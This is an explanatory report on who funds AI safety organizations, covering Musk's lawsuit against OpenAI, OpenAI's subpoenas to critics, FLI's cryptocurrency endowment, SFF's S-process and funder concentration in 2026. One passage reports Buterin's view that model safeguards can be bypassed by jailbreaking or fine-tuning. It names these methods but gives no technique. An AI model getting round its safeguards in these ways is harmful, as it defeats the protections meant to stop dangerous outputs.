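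Elon Musk left OpenAI in 2018, after the other founders refused to let him run it. He made his last contribution in 2020, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. But once he had left, OpenAI could no longer expect him to supply the rest of the promised $1 billion. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that could take money from investors, and Microsoft put in $1 billion, more than seven times what all the donors had given.

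Musk was considering a for-profit company for OpenAI before he left, so his exit alone doesn't explain its change from a charity to a business. He had doubted the nonprofit structure from the start, writing in November 2015 that it "doesn't seem optimal". In September 2017 he registered a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, as OpenAI's proposed future structure. Both facts come from a timeline by OpenAI, which chose the documents to defend itself against him.

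Elon Musk's departure probably affected when OpenAI sought investors, and on whose terms, more than whether it sought them. If he had given everything he offered, OpenAI might have remained a charity for longer, but about nine-tenths of its money would have come from him, and he wanted to run it.

### What the trial decided

Musk sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of taking his donations for a charity and then enriching themselves through a business. He sought $150 billion. The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury unanimously found that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed his claims.

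The jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to the Free Press Journal's *The judge, jury never actually ruled on the merits*. He argued that he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's restructuring only in 2023. The jury found that he had known of the plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal. The judge thought an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

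The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promises (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The case therefore left open how far a major donor can hold a nonprofit to its founding purpose, but it suggested that a donor who thinks a nonprofit has abandoned its mission should not wait several years to complain.

By then OpenAI had finished changing its structure. Its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company and formally governs it, though the two have largely the same board members, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. More than 60 organizations joined a coalition to press for the nonprofit's assets to stay in public service. Most of them were not opposing OpenAI on Musk's behalf, but some groups that shared their objection soon had to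 prove that they weren't.

### The 2025 subpoenas

In February 2025 Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI, which refused. That April, OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims accusing him of a campaign of harassment, and in August the judge let them go ahead, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). OpenAI could now argue that anyone who might have helped Musk held relevant evidence. It used subpoenas, legally binding orders to hand over documents, which can go to people outside a lawsuit.

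OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to Landymore in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*. They included FLI and Encode, which worked on SB 53, a California law that requires safety disclosures from large AI companies and protects whistleblowers. OpenAI also subpoenaed the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigned against its restructuring, and the advocacy groups LASST and Eko.

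A sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the subpoena's demands. Several asked about Musk, including any gifts from him and any part he had played in founding Encode. Others asked for the name of every funder, with the date and amount of each gift, and for all documents about SB 53, whether or not they mentioned Musk. Two listed FLI with Musk, Meta and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and so demanded Encode's messages to FLI about OpenAI as though FLI were one of Musk's companies.

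Encode and the Midas Project denied any connection to Musk. Calvin wrote that Musk did not fund Encode and that nobody there had ever spoken to him. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, wrote that if OpenAI had asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". He had also publicly argued that Musk's company, xAI, was run so badly that it made OpenAI look saintly.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas routine. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position, and Kwon said it had not fully disclosed its funding. It seemed odd to him that a safety group would side with Musk, and he wanted to know whether Encode was working with OpenAI's competitors. He also suggested that the Midas Project had suddenly appeared after Musk sued. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, wanted the groups to reveal whether their backers owned stakes in OpenAI's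 rivals, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

O'Leary's question was reasonable in a field that had depended on a few technologists' money for two decades. Musk had competed with OpenAI since 2023 and had funded at least one of its critics, FLI. A group that took a rival's money and then lobbied against OpenAI would have a conflict of interest that legislators should know about.

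The evidence that these groups had such backers was weak. By Johnston's own account, the Midas Project started in the spring of 2024, within weeks of Musk's first lawsuit, but so did much other criticism of OpenAI. Suspicion fell on CANI, another critical group, partly because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The elderly couple behind the company had named it after the street, which used to be Tesla Street.

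Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, made the most careful case against the subpoenas. He thought OpenAI was entitled to ask third parties about Musk's alleged harassment, provided it had grounds and kept the questions narrow. But Encode had filed a friend-of-the-court brief, as nonprofits often do, which did not make it a party to the lawsuit. The brief also included information about its funding. LASST, the Midas Project and Eko had filed no brief, but all four groups had campaigned against the restructuring. Page had too, alongside several of them.

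Some of OpenAI's own staff were uneasy too. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the company should avoid becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

### Who paid for the suspicion

OpenAI seems to have learned very little from the subpoenas. Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that on 29 August 2025 a magistrate judge blocked further demands about Musk's bid and Meta's role for the time being. The court had become concerned about how much OpenAI was trying to obtain. Calvin's lawyers objected to handing over his private messages and, he says, never heard back. In October, Kwon said this stage of the case had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. In his public defence, he named no payment from Musk to any of the groups.

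The groups were still harmed. Encode had three full-time employees, and Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his career. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that when Johnston looked for legal insurance afterwards, every insurer refused him, at least one of them explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. He described being uninsurable as another way of limiting what a group can say. OpenAI may not have intended that, but it limits a small charity either way.

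If the subpoenas were meant to silence anyone, they mostly failed. Encode kept working on SB 53, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. Calvin had spoken to the San Francisco Standard about the subpoena, but he waited until after the signing to tell the full story because he didn't want to distract from the bill. Johnston thought a less experienced or more easily intimidated person might have given in.

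FLI was the only subpoenaed group known to have taken Musk's money. His last gift came four years before the subpoena, and FLI had spent those years calling for restrictions that would have applied to xAI as well as OpenAI. Still, some scrutiny was a foreseeable result of accepting money from a man who later became OpenAI's competitor, and FLI could afford lawyers.

The groups with no known tie to Musk were the least able to bear the cost of the subpoenas. When FTX collapsed, the harm to grantees matched their dependence on its money fairly closely, since what they owed depended on how much they had received, and how badly that hurt depended on what other money they had. The subpoenas instead went to critics of OpenAI and did the most damage to the smallest groups. An insurer deciding whether to cover the Midas Project had no need to find out who funded it, because a lawsuit is expensive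 whether or not the suspicion behind it is true.

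## Ways of limiting one donor's control, and how they worked

When FTX collapsed, the grant recipients that coped best had savings or other donors. An AI risk organization can protect itself in the same way with one gift large enough to fund it for years, or with many small donors. It can also refuse money from companies whose influence it fears. A donor who thinks he has too much power can ask other people to choose the grants. FLI, MIRI and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) have tried these methods, with mixed results.

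### How a joke currency paid for FLI

In August 2020 someone using the name Ryoshi created the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu and sent half of the coins to Vitalik Buterin as a marketing stunt. In a parody of a technical white paper, Ryoshi wrote that the coin would grow and survive as long as Buterin did not sell (Fortune, 2021).

Buterin started giving the coins away in May 2021. One donation, of about a tenth of the coins available, cut the price by a third and the currency's total value by nearly $4 billion. He also sent a large number to FLI, assuming it could turn only a small part of them into cash, perhaps $10 million to $25 million. That was a sensible guess, given how far a single donation lowered the price.

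FLI did at least 20 times better. Buterin says it cashed out about $500 million, and its tax filings support that figure. According to ProPublica, FLI recorded contributions of $670.5 million in 2021, nearly all of which must have been Buterin's coins. It lost $123.6 million on asset sales that year, which leaves about $547 million. FLI had spent $468,809 in 2020, and even after the losses, the gift was almost 50 times what it had spent in its first seven years.

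The people who bought the coins from FLI supplied the cash, and most of them presumably wanted to make money from a meme and weren't thinking about AI. They had no say in what FLI did next. Buterin gave up his say by attaching no conditions to the donation.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) first announced a much smaller use for the money, a $25 million grants programme lasting several years. It named the project grants after Shiba Inu and the fellowships after Buterin, and thanked both him and the coin's supporters. Two years later, VICE World News reported Buterin's gift as $25 million, probably confusing it with the size of this programme.

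FLI's programme covered more than AI. Its first aim was to reduce the risk of extinction directly, for example by aligning AI with people's interests. FLI also listed dangers that could wreck international cooperation, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics, an arms race in autonomous weapons and nationalism inflamed by biased media. It wanted to pay for institutions that help countries cooperate and for work on hopeful visions of the future.

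### Buterin's break with FLI

On 13 March 2026, nine days after FLI released the Pro-Human AI Declaration, Buterin wrote on X that he and FLI had grown apart. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes much of the post. He recalled that FLI had pitched him a "comprehensive roadmap" covering biological, nuclear and AI risks, as well as work on peace and helping people find out what is true. He thought FLI had since moved to large-scale political and cultural campaigning about AI, which he had not agreed to support.

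His memory of the pitch closely fits the 2021 programme, and his description of the change fits what the Future of Life Institute (FLI) does now. In December 2026 its home page listed four recent projects, all about AI: an assembly, a safety index that grades companies, the declaration, and the Protect What's Human advertising campaign. FLI files three of the four under communications. It has narrowed its programme without abandoning the old one. It still lists biotechnology and nuclear weapons among its subjects, and its work for a treaty on autonomous weapons goes back to concerns it named in 2021.

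Buterin mainly worried that coordinated political action with a large pool of money "can easily lead to unintended outcomes", and that it could solve problems in a way that was "both authoritarian and fragile" even if nobody intended that.

He gave biosafety as his example. He said FLI's main approach was to put guards into AI models and into the machines that make biological material, so that they refuse to produce anything dangerous. He called this fragile because people can get around the guards by jailbreaking a model (tricking it into ignoring its rules) or fine-tuning it (retraining it slightly). In his account, relying on guards alone leads people to want to ban open-source AI, because anyone can strip the guards from an open-source model, and then to back one well-meaning company and stop everyone else from catching up. He thought this would backfire because it would "make the rest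 of the world your enemy".

The first part of this argument is stronger than the rest. Guards do fail, and relying on them completely would be a mistake. But a guard that stops most careless or unskilled people is still useful alongside other defences, and Buterin objected to putting "all your eggs" in that basket. He also gave no sign that FLI had reached the last step. In a 2025 statement, FLI called for a ban on superintelligence that would apply to every company, and it refuses money from Anthropic, the company most likely to present itself as the well-meaning one.

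Buterin and FLI agree on more than their quarrel suggests. In the same post, he praised the Pro-Human declaration as a "very good philosophical path forward" because it put keeping humans in charge ahead of any one country or company. On 5 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* reported a new essay in which he criticized a plan for a supposedly safe laboratory to seek a decisive lead over its rivals. He instead proposed open access to models, defences spread among many people, cryptographic checks and international oversight. FLI would probably accept international oversight but dispute open access to models.

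Thiel similarly fears a world authority over AI. Two early donors to the field, who disagree about whether to slow AI down, have both warned that groups they once funded could lead the world towards authoritarian rule. When they donated, neither asked for a say in those groups' politics or could have predicted those politics from the groups' work at the time.

FLI can answer the complaint about its change of direction by arguing that a charity that kept to a plan drawn up before ChatGPT would have been neglecting its mission. In 2021 few voters had used a chatbot. By 2026 AI companies were far more powerful, governments were writing rules for them, and most AI safety groups had put more work into policy. On its finances page, FLI still describes Buterin's gift as "major" and "unconditional", and says it helps guarantee the independence FLI needs "to pursue our mission without compromise".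 Buterin did not dispute FLI's right to spend the money this way.

Buterin could only complain, because FLI already had his money, whereas Thiel could stop giving to MIRI when he lost sympathy with it. FLI kept the declaration, the advertising and the partnership with Florida that it had announced four days before Buterin's post. This is what Pfeffer and Salancik's theory predicts of an organization that already holds what it needs. If FLI had defied Buterin while waiting for his next gift, that would be much better evidence against the theory.

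The anonymous investor who gave MIRI $15.6 million in the same month as Buterin's gifts capped how much of it MIRI could spend each year until 2024. The cap prevented a sudden expansion but left the choice of work to MIRI. A similar cap might have suited Buterin, who objected partly to the scale of FLI's campaigning, but he had little reason to set one because he expected his gift to be worth $25 million, not $500 million.

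### Who holds the money

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) no longer holds most of what Buterin gave it. Its net assets fell from $537.1 million at the end of 2021 to $11.6 million at the end of 2022. FLI's *Statements of Financial Position* attribute almost all of the fall to grants of $372.7 million to other charities and investment losses of $150.8 million. The investment losses equaled 28% of FLI's net assets at the start of the year.

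One of FLI's 2022 grants, for $162.6 million, set up a new charity, the Lightcone Foundation. It is unrelated to Lightcone Infrastructure, the project behind LessWrong that FTX's estate sued. The foundation's tax filing, as summarized by Siviq, shows revenue of $163.3 million in 2022 and assets of $147.7 million at the end of that year, although Kindora, a database of charities, dates the transfer to 2025. The other $210 million of FLI's 2022 grants went to other charities.

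In 2025 the Lightcone Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $45,197,838, which was 99% of FLI's revenue. All other donors together gave about $37,000. The audit in FLI's *Financial Statements* therefore includes a warning that FLI relies on a single donor. The warning is accurate but slightly misleading, because the donor is a related charity that FLI created with Buterin's money. On its finances page, FLI describes the arrangement as "funds functioning as an endowment".

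The same people run both charities. Anthony Aguirre, who runs FLI, sits on Lightcone's board, and Kindora lists FLI's president, Max Tegmark, as Lightcone's leader. In its 2022 filing, the foundation also disclosed a family relationship between its board president and treasurer. FLI's 2024 tax filing lists as its board the five people who founded it ten years earlier, including Tallinn.

Buterin's gift therefore moved control from donors to founders. Relatives and co-founders govern many charities, and founders who care about a mission may protect it better than a donor would. But nobody outside the founders' circle can now make FLI reconsider by withholding money. A member organization has to satisfy its members and a grantee its funder, while FLI has to satisfy the tax authorities, its auditors and the public. Of these, only the public would care whether it was running the right campaign.

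FLI has used its freedom to increase its spending from $17.4 million in 2024 to $46.2 million in 2025. Nearly all of the money came from the Lightcone Foundation. The table lists the main items.

| FLI's spending in 2025 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to other charities | $26.7 million | 58% |
| Marketing and communications | $5.8 million | 13% |
| Payroll | $5.0 million | 11% |
| Legal and professional fees | $4.4 million | 9% |
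| Contracts and awards | $2.0 million | 4% |
| Travel, events and everything else | $2.3 million | 5% |

FLI gave well over half of the money to other groups, so it has become a donor on which other charities depend. Marketing was the largest expense in its own programmes, at about a third of spending, ahead of staff. This supports Buterin's description of FLI as a campaigning organization, although FLI spends more on grants than on all of its campaigning.

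If Lightcone keeps giving at this rate, its endowment may not last long. A charity that wants an endowment to last indefinitely usually spends about 5% of it a year, so Lightcone would need around $900 million to give FLI $45 million annually on that basis. It had less than a sixth of that at the end of 2022. Since then it has given FLI the $45.2 million and an earlier $21.05 million, along with $8.5 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Kindora dates the $21.05 million grant to 2026, but it is probably most of the $21.1 million in contributions that FLI reported for 2024.

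Those grants alone would have reduced Lightcone's $147.7 million to about $73 million by the end of 2025, enough for a little over a year and a half of support at the 2025 rate. Good investment returns or new gifts could have left Lightcone with much more, and grants that Kindora does not list could have left it with less. FLI may be able to draw on money in other charities, but it had only $4.3 million of its own, about a month's spending. Unless it has other reserves, FLI will have to cut back or find new donors within a few years, and its independence will then look temporary.

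### Rules about whose money to accept

FLI also protects itself by refusing some donors. It accepts no money from governments, large technology companies, or companies trying to build AGI. In November 2026, its finances page listed Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI as examples of such companies.

The rule addresses one of the most common suspicions about AI risk organizations, that they attack one company on behalf of another. When OpenAI subpoenaed FLI in 2025, it wanted to know about this kind of connection to other companies. A published rule that names a famous former donor's company is easy for a journalist or a judge to understand.

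But the rule would not have stopped any of the gifts that embarrassed FLI. Musk made his 2015 pledge as an individual, eight years before he announced xAI, and gave the 2021 money through his charitable foundation. FLI's page mentions companies but not their owners, so someone whose fortune is in Anthropic shares could apparently still give, as could Musk's foundation. Tallinn is a former investor in DeepMind. A rule against every donor with money in AI would be much harder to apply, because anyone who owns an ordinary share fund owns a little of Google and Microsoft.

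The rule has also cost FLI very little so far. FLI raised $85,000 from individuals and new donors in 2024, according to the June 2026 version of its finances page, and it did even less fundraising in 2025. A group living on an endowment can refuse almost any donor, but the same rule would cost a small charity with three months' salary in the bank far more, which is probably why groups tend to adopt such rules after they have secured funding.

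FLI's rule against taking money from companies and governments is meant to limit their influence, but it may later increase the influence of other donors. The rule excludes two of the largest alternatives to rich individuals and their foundations. If the endowment runs down, resource dependence theory predicts that the remaining donors will have more power over FLI.

Tallinn's position shows how hard it is to write an honest rule about a donor who is also an insider. He has sat on FLI's board since its founding, and the tax filings list him as an unpaid director. In June 2026 FLI's page said that donors do not influence its positions "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn". This was unusually frank, but also alarming, because it did not specify how much influence he had.

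By November the Future of Life Institute had rewritten the passage. The new version says that Tallinn has donated in the past, that he is one of five directors, and that the board's conflict-of-interest rules apply to him too. It adds that no *other* donor influences FLI's positions, which still implies that he does. FLI had also changed its account of who decides its policy positions. In June it said that the board and staff decided them together. In November it said that the staff developed them and the board made sure they fitted the mission.

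If the new account is right, the board has a smaller part in choosing positions, and Tallinn has less influence, than the old one implied. FLI did not announce a change in procedure on the page, so it may only be describing its existing practice better. The November wording is more informative, because one vote in five is a definite amount of power. But votes are a poor measure of a co-founder's influence, which comes mostly from his knowledge and his old friendships with the other directors. He would probably have much the same influence if he had never donated to FLI.

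A conflict-of-interest policy can, for instance, keep a director out of a vote on a grant to a company he has invested in. It can't easily address a general outlook that he shares with the organization he helped to found, and it probably shouldn't try. The donor-control view and the ideas-first view lead to the same prediction in this case, because the donor is also one of the people with the ideas.

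### How SFF chooses grants

Tallinn gives most visibly through SFF, where he has handled his own power differently. SFF organized about $152 million in gifts and grants between 2019 and 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of its home page. The yearly total grew from $2 million in 2019 to $41 million in 2024, then fell to $35 million in 2025, spread over 89 grants. Once or twice a year, SFF asks a group of "recommenders" to work out where the money should go, using a method it calls the S-process (the S stands for "simulation").

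In a typical round, SFF looks for recommenders with a variety of views, some of whom have served before. They read the applications, declare any conflicts of interest, and vote at the first meeting on which conflicts count. A recommender with a conflict can answer questions about the applicant but can't otherwise join the discussion or fund the applicant. The recommenders divide up the applicants to investigate.

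Each recommender then gives every applicant a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do given how much the applicant already has. Most curves slope downwards, because a group's first $100,000 might pay for its only researcher, while its tenth $100,000 might pay for nicer offices. The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders to show how much he wants to rely on each one's judgment. A computer simulates how the recommenders would spend the money if the donor divided it among them according to those curves. They discuss the result, revise their curves and run the simulation again. The donor can adjust the amounts at the end.

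In a small invented example, a donor has $600,000 and two recommenders, Ana and Ben, who each get $300,000 to spend in steps of $100,000. A laboratory, a campaign and a think tank have applied. The table gives each recommender's scores for the first, second and third $100,000 that each group might receive, whoever pays it.

| Recommender | Applicant | First $100,000 | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
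| Ana | Laboratory | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Ana | Campaign | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana | Think tank | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | Laboratory | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | Campaign | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Ben | Think tank | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Ana and Ben take turns, and each puts the next $100,000 where it scores highest.

1. Ana funds the laboratory, which she scores at 10.
2. Ben funds the campaign, at 9.
3. Ana funds the laboratory again. Its second $100,000 is worth 8 to her, more than the 6 she gives the think tank.
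4. Ben funds the campaign again, at 5. He likes the laboratory too, but it already has $200,000 and a third step is worth only 1 to him.
5. Ana funds the think tank, at 6.
6. Ben funds the campaign a third time, at 2.

The laboratory receives $200,000, the campaign $300,000 and the think tank $100,000. The campaign gets the most, although Ana thinks it is nearly worthless, because Ben badly wants to fund it and she has no veto. If both recommenders had to approve every grant, the campaign would have received nothing. SFF intends this effect, and according to its *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement*, the process favours grants that at least one recommender is excited about over grants that everybody finds acceptable.

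Now suppose the donor trusts Ana more and gives her four steps and Ben two. The first five steps go as before. Ana takes the sixth and gives the think tank its second $100,000, which she values at 3. All three groups end with $200,000. The campaign gets $100,000 less than before because the donor relied less on Ben, even though the donor expressed no opinion about the campaign.

The S-process removes much of the power that Lewars complained about, which lets one badly informed programme officer decide whether a group survives. An applicant needs only one enthusiast among several recommenders, and recommenders who dislike its project can't block it. This should help odd and unpopular projects, but it also means that one recommender can get a bad idea funded, which matters in a field where some projects could speed up the dangers they are meant to reduce. The main protections against this are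 the discussions between rounds of scoring and the donor's final adjustments.

Tallinn keeps a good deal of power under this system. He sets the size of the budget, decides how much to rely on each recommender, and can change the final amounts or give outside the process. In the 2024 round he was the only donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes twelve recommenders on three tracks, called Main, Fairness and Freedom. Six agreed to let SFF publish their names. They included Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, widely read bloggers in the rationalist community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, and Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the effective altruist careers charity 80,000 Hours. Irene Solaiman, who has worked on AI policy at Hugging Face, served on the Fairness track.

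The extra tracks presumably gave some money to people with different priorities from the main group's. But three of the six named recommenders came from the same circles as Tallinn and many of the applicants, so delegation changed the people choosing more than the community they came from. If Tallinn asked strangers, their choices would probably be more independent but might be less well informed.

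He has also told applicants his priorities for SFF, which include efforts to restrict AI, such as certification of data centres, speed limits on development, liability laws, compulsory labels, committees that could veto dangerous projects, and off-switches. He also wants to fund constructive work, including AI that assists human intelligence, AI for health care, safety specifications for AI systems, and controls built into computer hardware.

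Some of these interests are old. The off-switches, for example, recall the "tripwires" he had hoped for from SIAI in 2011. His published list makes his wishes much easier to follow than they were then, and groups that need money from SFF have a strong reason to describe their work in its terms. On the dependence view, this could affect what they do even before a recommender scores their applications. But the list also lets applicants and critics see what he wants to fund, whereas even Karnofsky had to guess what Thiel was paying for.

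The list is also relevant to Ahmed's remark that people who want to stop AI development are poorly funded. Speed limits and vetoes fall short of a complete halt, but most AI companies would dislike them, and one of the field's oldest donors is openly offering to pay people to argue for them.

In 2026 Oliver Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, which uses the S-process in four shorter rounds a year, with initial money from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others. In a round with several donors, Tallinn would no longer be able to set the budget alone, as he could in the 2024 round.

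### MIRI's appeal to small donors

MIRI ran no fundraisers between 2019 and late 2025. It had little need to after receiving about $20 million from Buterin and the anonymous Ethereum investor in 2021. In December 2025 it asked the public for $6 million, and SFF offered to match up to $1.6 million. About 350 people gave a total of $1,802,437, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). This secured the whole match and brought the total to $3.4 million, a little under 57% of the target.

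Only with the match included was the fundraiser the strongest in MIRI's history, as MIRI described it. Individuals gave $1.8 million, well below the $2.5 million raised in 2017. The number of donors was almost the same as in 2018, when 348 people gave, although AI had become far more widely discussed since then.

The mix of donors is more encouraging for MIRI. The 155 returning donors supplied 62% of the money, averaging about $7,200 each, while the 195 new donors averaged about $3,500. An organization that can still attract new supporters after six years without asking for donations has some protection against losing its old ones.

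These donations averaged about $5,150, which is fairly large by the standards of most charities, and roughly 50 people gave around $5,000 or more. The donors MIRI thanked by name included Edwin Evans, Tallinn's partner in the 2010 matching challenge. MIRI's total counts all anonymous donors as one person, so the true number of donors was somewhat higher.

SFF's match makes the appeal harder to judge. The fundraiser was aimed at individuals, but 47% of the total came through SFF's process, which Tallinn largely funds. The match may have drawn in money that MIRI would not otherwise have received. Donors gave 71% of their $1.8 million on or after 25 December, including $582,427 on New Year's Eve, and MIRI says that many of them were trying to secure the match. But 31 December is also the last day for Americans to make gifts they can deduct from that year's taxes, and charities of every kind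 see a rush then.

Donors also do not always provide independent sources of money, even when there are many of them. MIRI noted that cryptocurrency prices fell through much of the last quarter of 2025, and that donors who hold cryptocurrency have given generously in boom years. If a large share of 350 donors own the same kind of asset, a crash affects all of those owners at once. The price of ether and other coins hurt MIRI's fundraisers in a similar way in 2018 and 2019.

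In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the $6 million target. Soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. The table combines these gifts with the fundraiser.

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| About 350 individuals | $1.8 million | 11% |
| SFF matching | $1.6 million | 10% |
| Anonymous donor | $2.9 million | 18% |
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10 million | 61% |
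| Total | $16.3 million | 100% |

By this measure, Moskovitz supplied three-fifths of the money from MIRI's broad appeal to the public. His fortune had also paid for most of the nearly $16 million that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI from 2016 onwards. MIRI's announcement credits the new gift to Moskovitz himself and does not mention his foundation, which used to publish both its reasons for supporting MIRI and its doubts.

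The 61% figure overstates how much MIRI needed Moskovitz. The fundraiser and the anonymous gift alone came to $6.3 million, slightly more than MIRI had asked for. In early 2026 MIRI passed a modest version of Lewars's test of whether other funders could replace the main one, because it could have carried out its plans for the year without Moskovitz, though with much smaller reserves. In 2010 SIAI could not have carried out its plans without Thiel.

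MIRI also did not have to change its message to get Moskovitz's money. Before the gift, Yudkowsky had called publicly for a treaty to rein in every AI company, and MIRI had told supporters that its strategy had changed a great deal since 2019. This order of events fits the ideas-first view, although MIRI may have had some idea of what Moskovitz would support.

MIRI said that the new money had roughly tripled its reserves, and that it could now hire people and plan ambitiously with much more confidence. It had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money. The 350 individual donors could not have spared it that work. To match what Moskovitz and the anonymous donor gave, MIRI would have needed about seven more such donors for each of the 350, and SFF's offer would not have grown as more people gave. But the individuals' gifts were evidence of support that no single patron can withdraw, and MIRI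 can go back to these donors the next time a large donor loses interest.

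## How concentrated the funding is in 2026

About 350 people gave to MIRI's last fundraiser, but Dustin Moskovitz supplied three-fifths of the money MIRI raised that winter. Coefficient Giving, which mainly spends his fortune, provided about 72% of what the main AI safety funders gave in 2025. Other funders are growing faster, so its share of the total will probably be smaller in 2026. But much of the new money comes from stock in the companies that AI risk organizations examine and criticize.

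### Coefficient Giving's share

Some of the larger funders are little known outside the field. Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018 by the barrister Natalie Cargill, advises wealthy donors on where to give. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit. Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy fund Schmidt Sciences. A former BlackRock portfolio manager started the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) to fill urgent gaps quickly. Manifund is an open platform where individual regrantors decide what to fund. BlueDot Impact trains people for careers in AI safety.

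The 2025 figures below come mostly from the funders' grant pages and announcements. The 2026 figures come from the funders' plans or from what they had given by June. All are approximate, and a dash means no forecast exists.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | 2026 (expected) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 72% | $1 billion | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11% | $350 million | 20% |
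| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250 million | 14% |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | 5% | $100 million | 6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 6% | $30 million | 2% |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0% | $20 million | 1% |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 2% | $20 million | 1% |
| AISTOF | $10 million | 2% | – | – |
| Manifund | $6 million | 1% | $6 million | under 1% |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3 million | under 1% | – | – |
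| BlueDot Impact | $0 | 0% | $4 million | under 1% |
| Total | $554 million | | $1.78 billion | |

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each supplier's share of a market and adding up the squares. The result, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, is 1 if there is a single supplier and 0.1 if there are ten of equal size. Squaring gives the largest suppliers most of the weight, so one supplier with 70% of a market adds 0.49 to the index, while seven with 10% each add a total of 0.07.

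The index fell from about 0.54 in 2025 to about 0.38 in 2026. Coefficient Giving's share contributed 0.521 of the 2025 total, Longview's 0.012 and everyone else's 0.008. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's share contributed 0.316, Longview's 0.039, the OpenAI Foundation's 0.020 and everyone else's 0.004. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration, which is 1.8 for 2025 and 2.6 for 2026. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated when its index is above 0.18, so the field would be far above that threshold in both years.

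The improvement depends on two organizations, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. They account for $540 million of the additional $626 million that funders other than Coefficient Giving expect to give in 2026 compared with 2025. Tallinn's fund is shrinking as a share of the field, from 6% to 2%. Thiel, Musk and Buterin have no organization of their own on the list.

Concentrated funding also affects large organizations more than people seeking small grants. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025 and Coefficient Giving made 226, but Manifund gave only about 1.5% as much money. Manifund's average grant was about $26,000, and Coefficient Giving's was $1.8 million. Someone who needs six months' salary can therefore apply to several funders, but an organization that needs $5 million a year has very few options. Jack Lewars's test is whether another funder could take over as such a group's main supporter.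 On these figures, only Longview, Tallinn's fund and Macroscopic could have done so for more than a few large groups in 2025, and it would have cost them much of their budgets.

### How far to trust the figures

The list counts some money twice. For example, Coefficient Giving has supported BlueDot, AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund, and Lightcone Commons received initial money from Moskovitz and Tallinn, who already appear elsewhere in the list. These overlaps are small compared with the totals, but the list also leaves out larger amounts. FLI gave $26.7 million to other charities in 2025, and including all of it would lower Coefficient Giving's share to 69%. Coefficient Giving's real share may have been higher, though, because the $400 million covers only the grants it has made public.

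The forecast for 2026 is much less reliable. About half of the $2 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to give away this year is for GiveWell's health charities, according to The Next Web. If AI safety received the other $1 billion, nothing would be left for farm animals or scientific research, which Coefficient Giving also funds. Either at least one of these numbers is wrong or they measure different things.

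Longview's $350 million is double what it appeared to have directed in the first half of the year, so one unusually large gift could have distorted it. The OpenAI Foundation's figure covers a programme on "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models. The next table recalculates the 2026 results with one change at a time.

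| Assumption | Coefficient Giving's share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Figures as listed | 56% | 0.38 |
| Coefficient Giving spends $500 million on AI safety | 39% | 0.27 |
| Longview gives nothing more after June | 62% | 0.43 |
| OpenAI Foundation left out | 65% | 0.48 |

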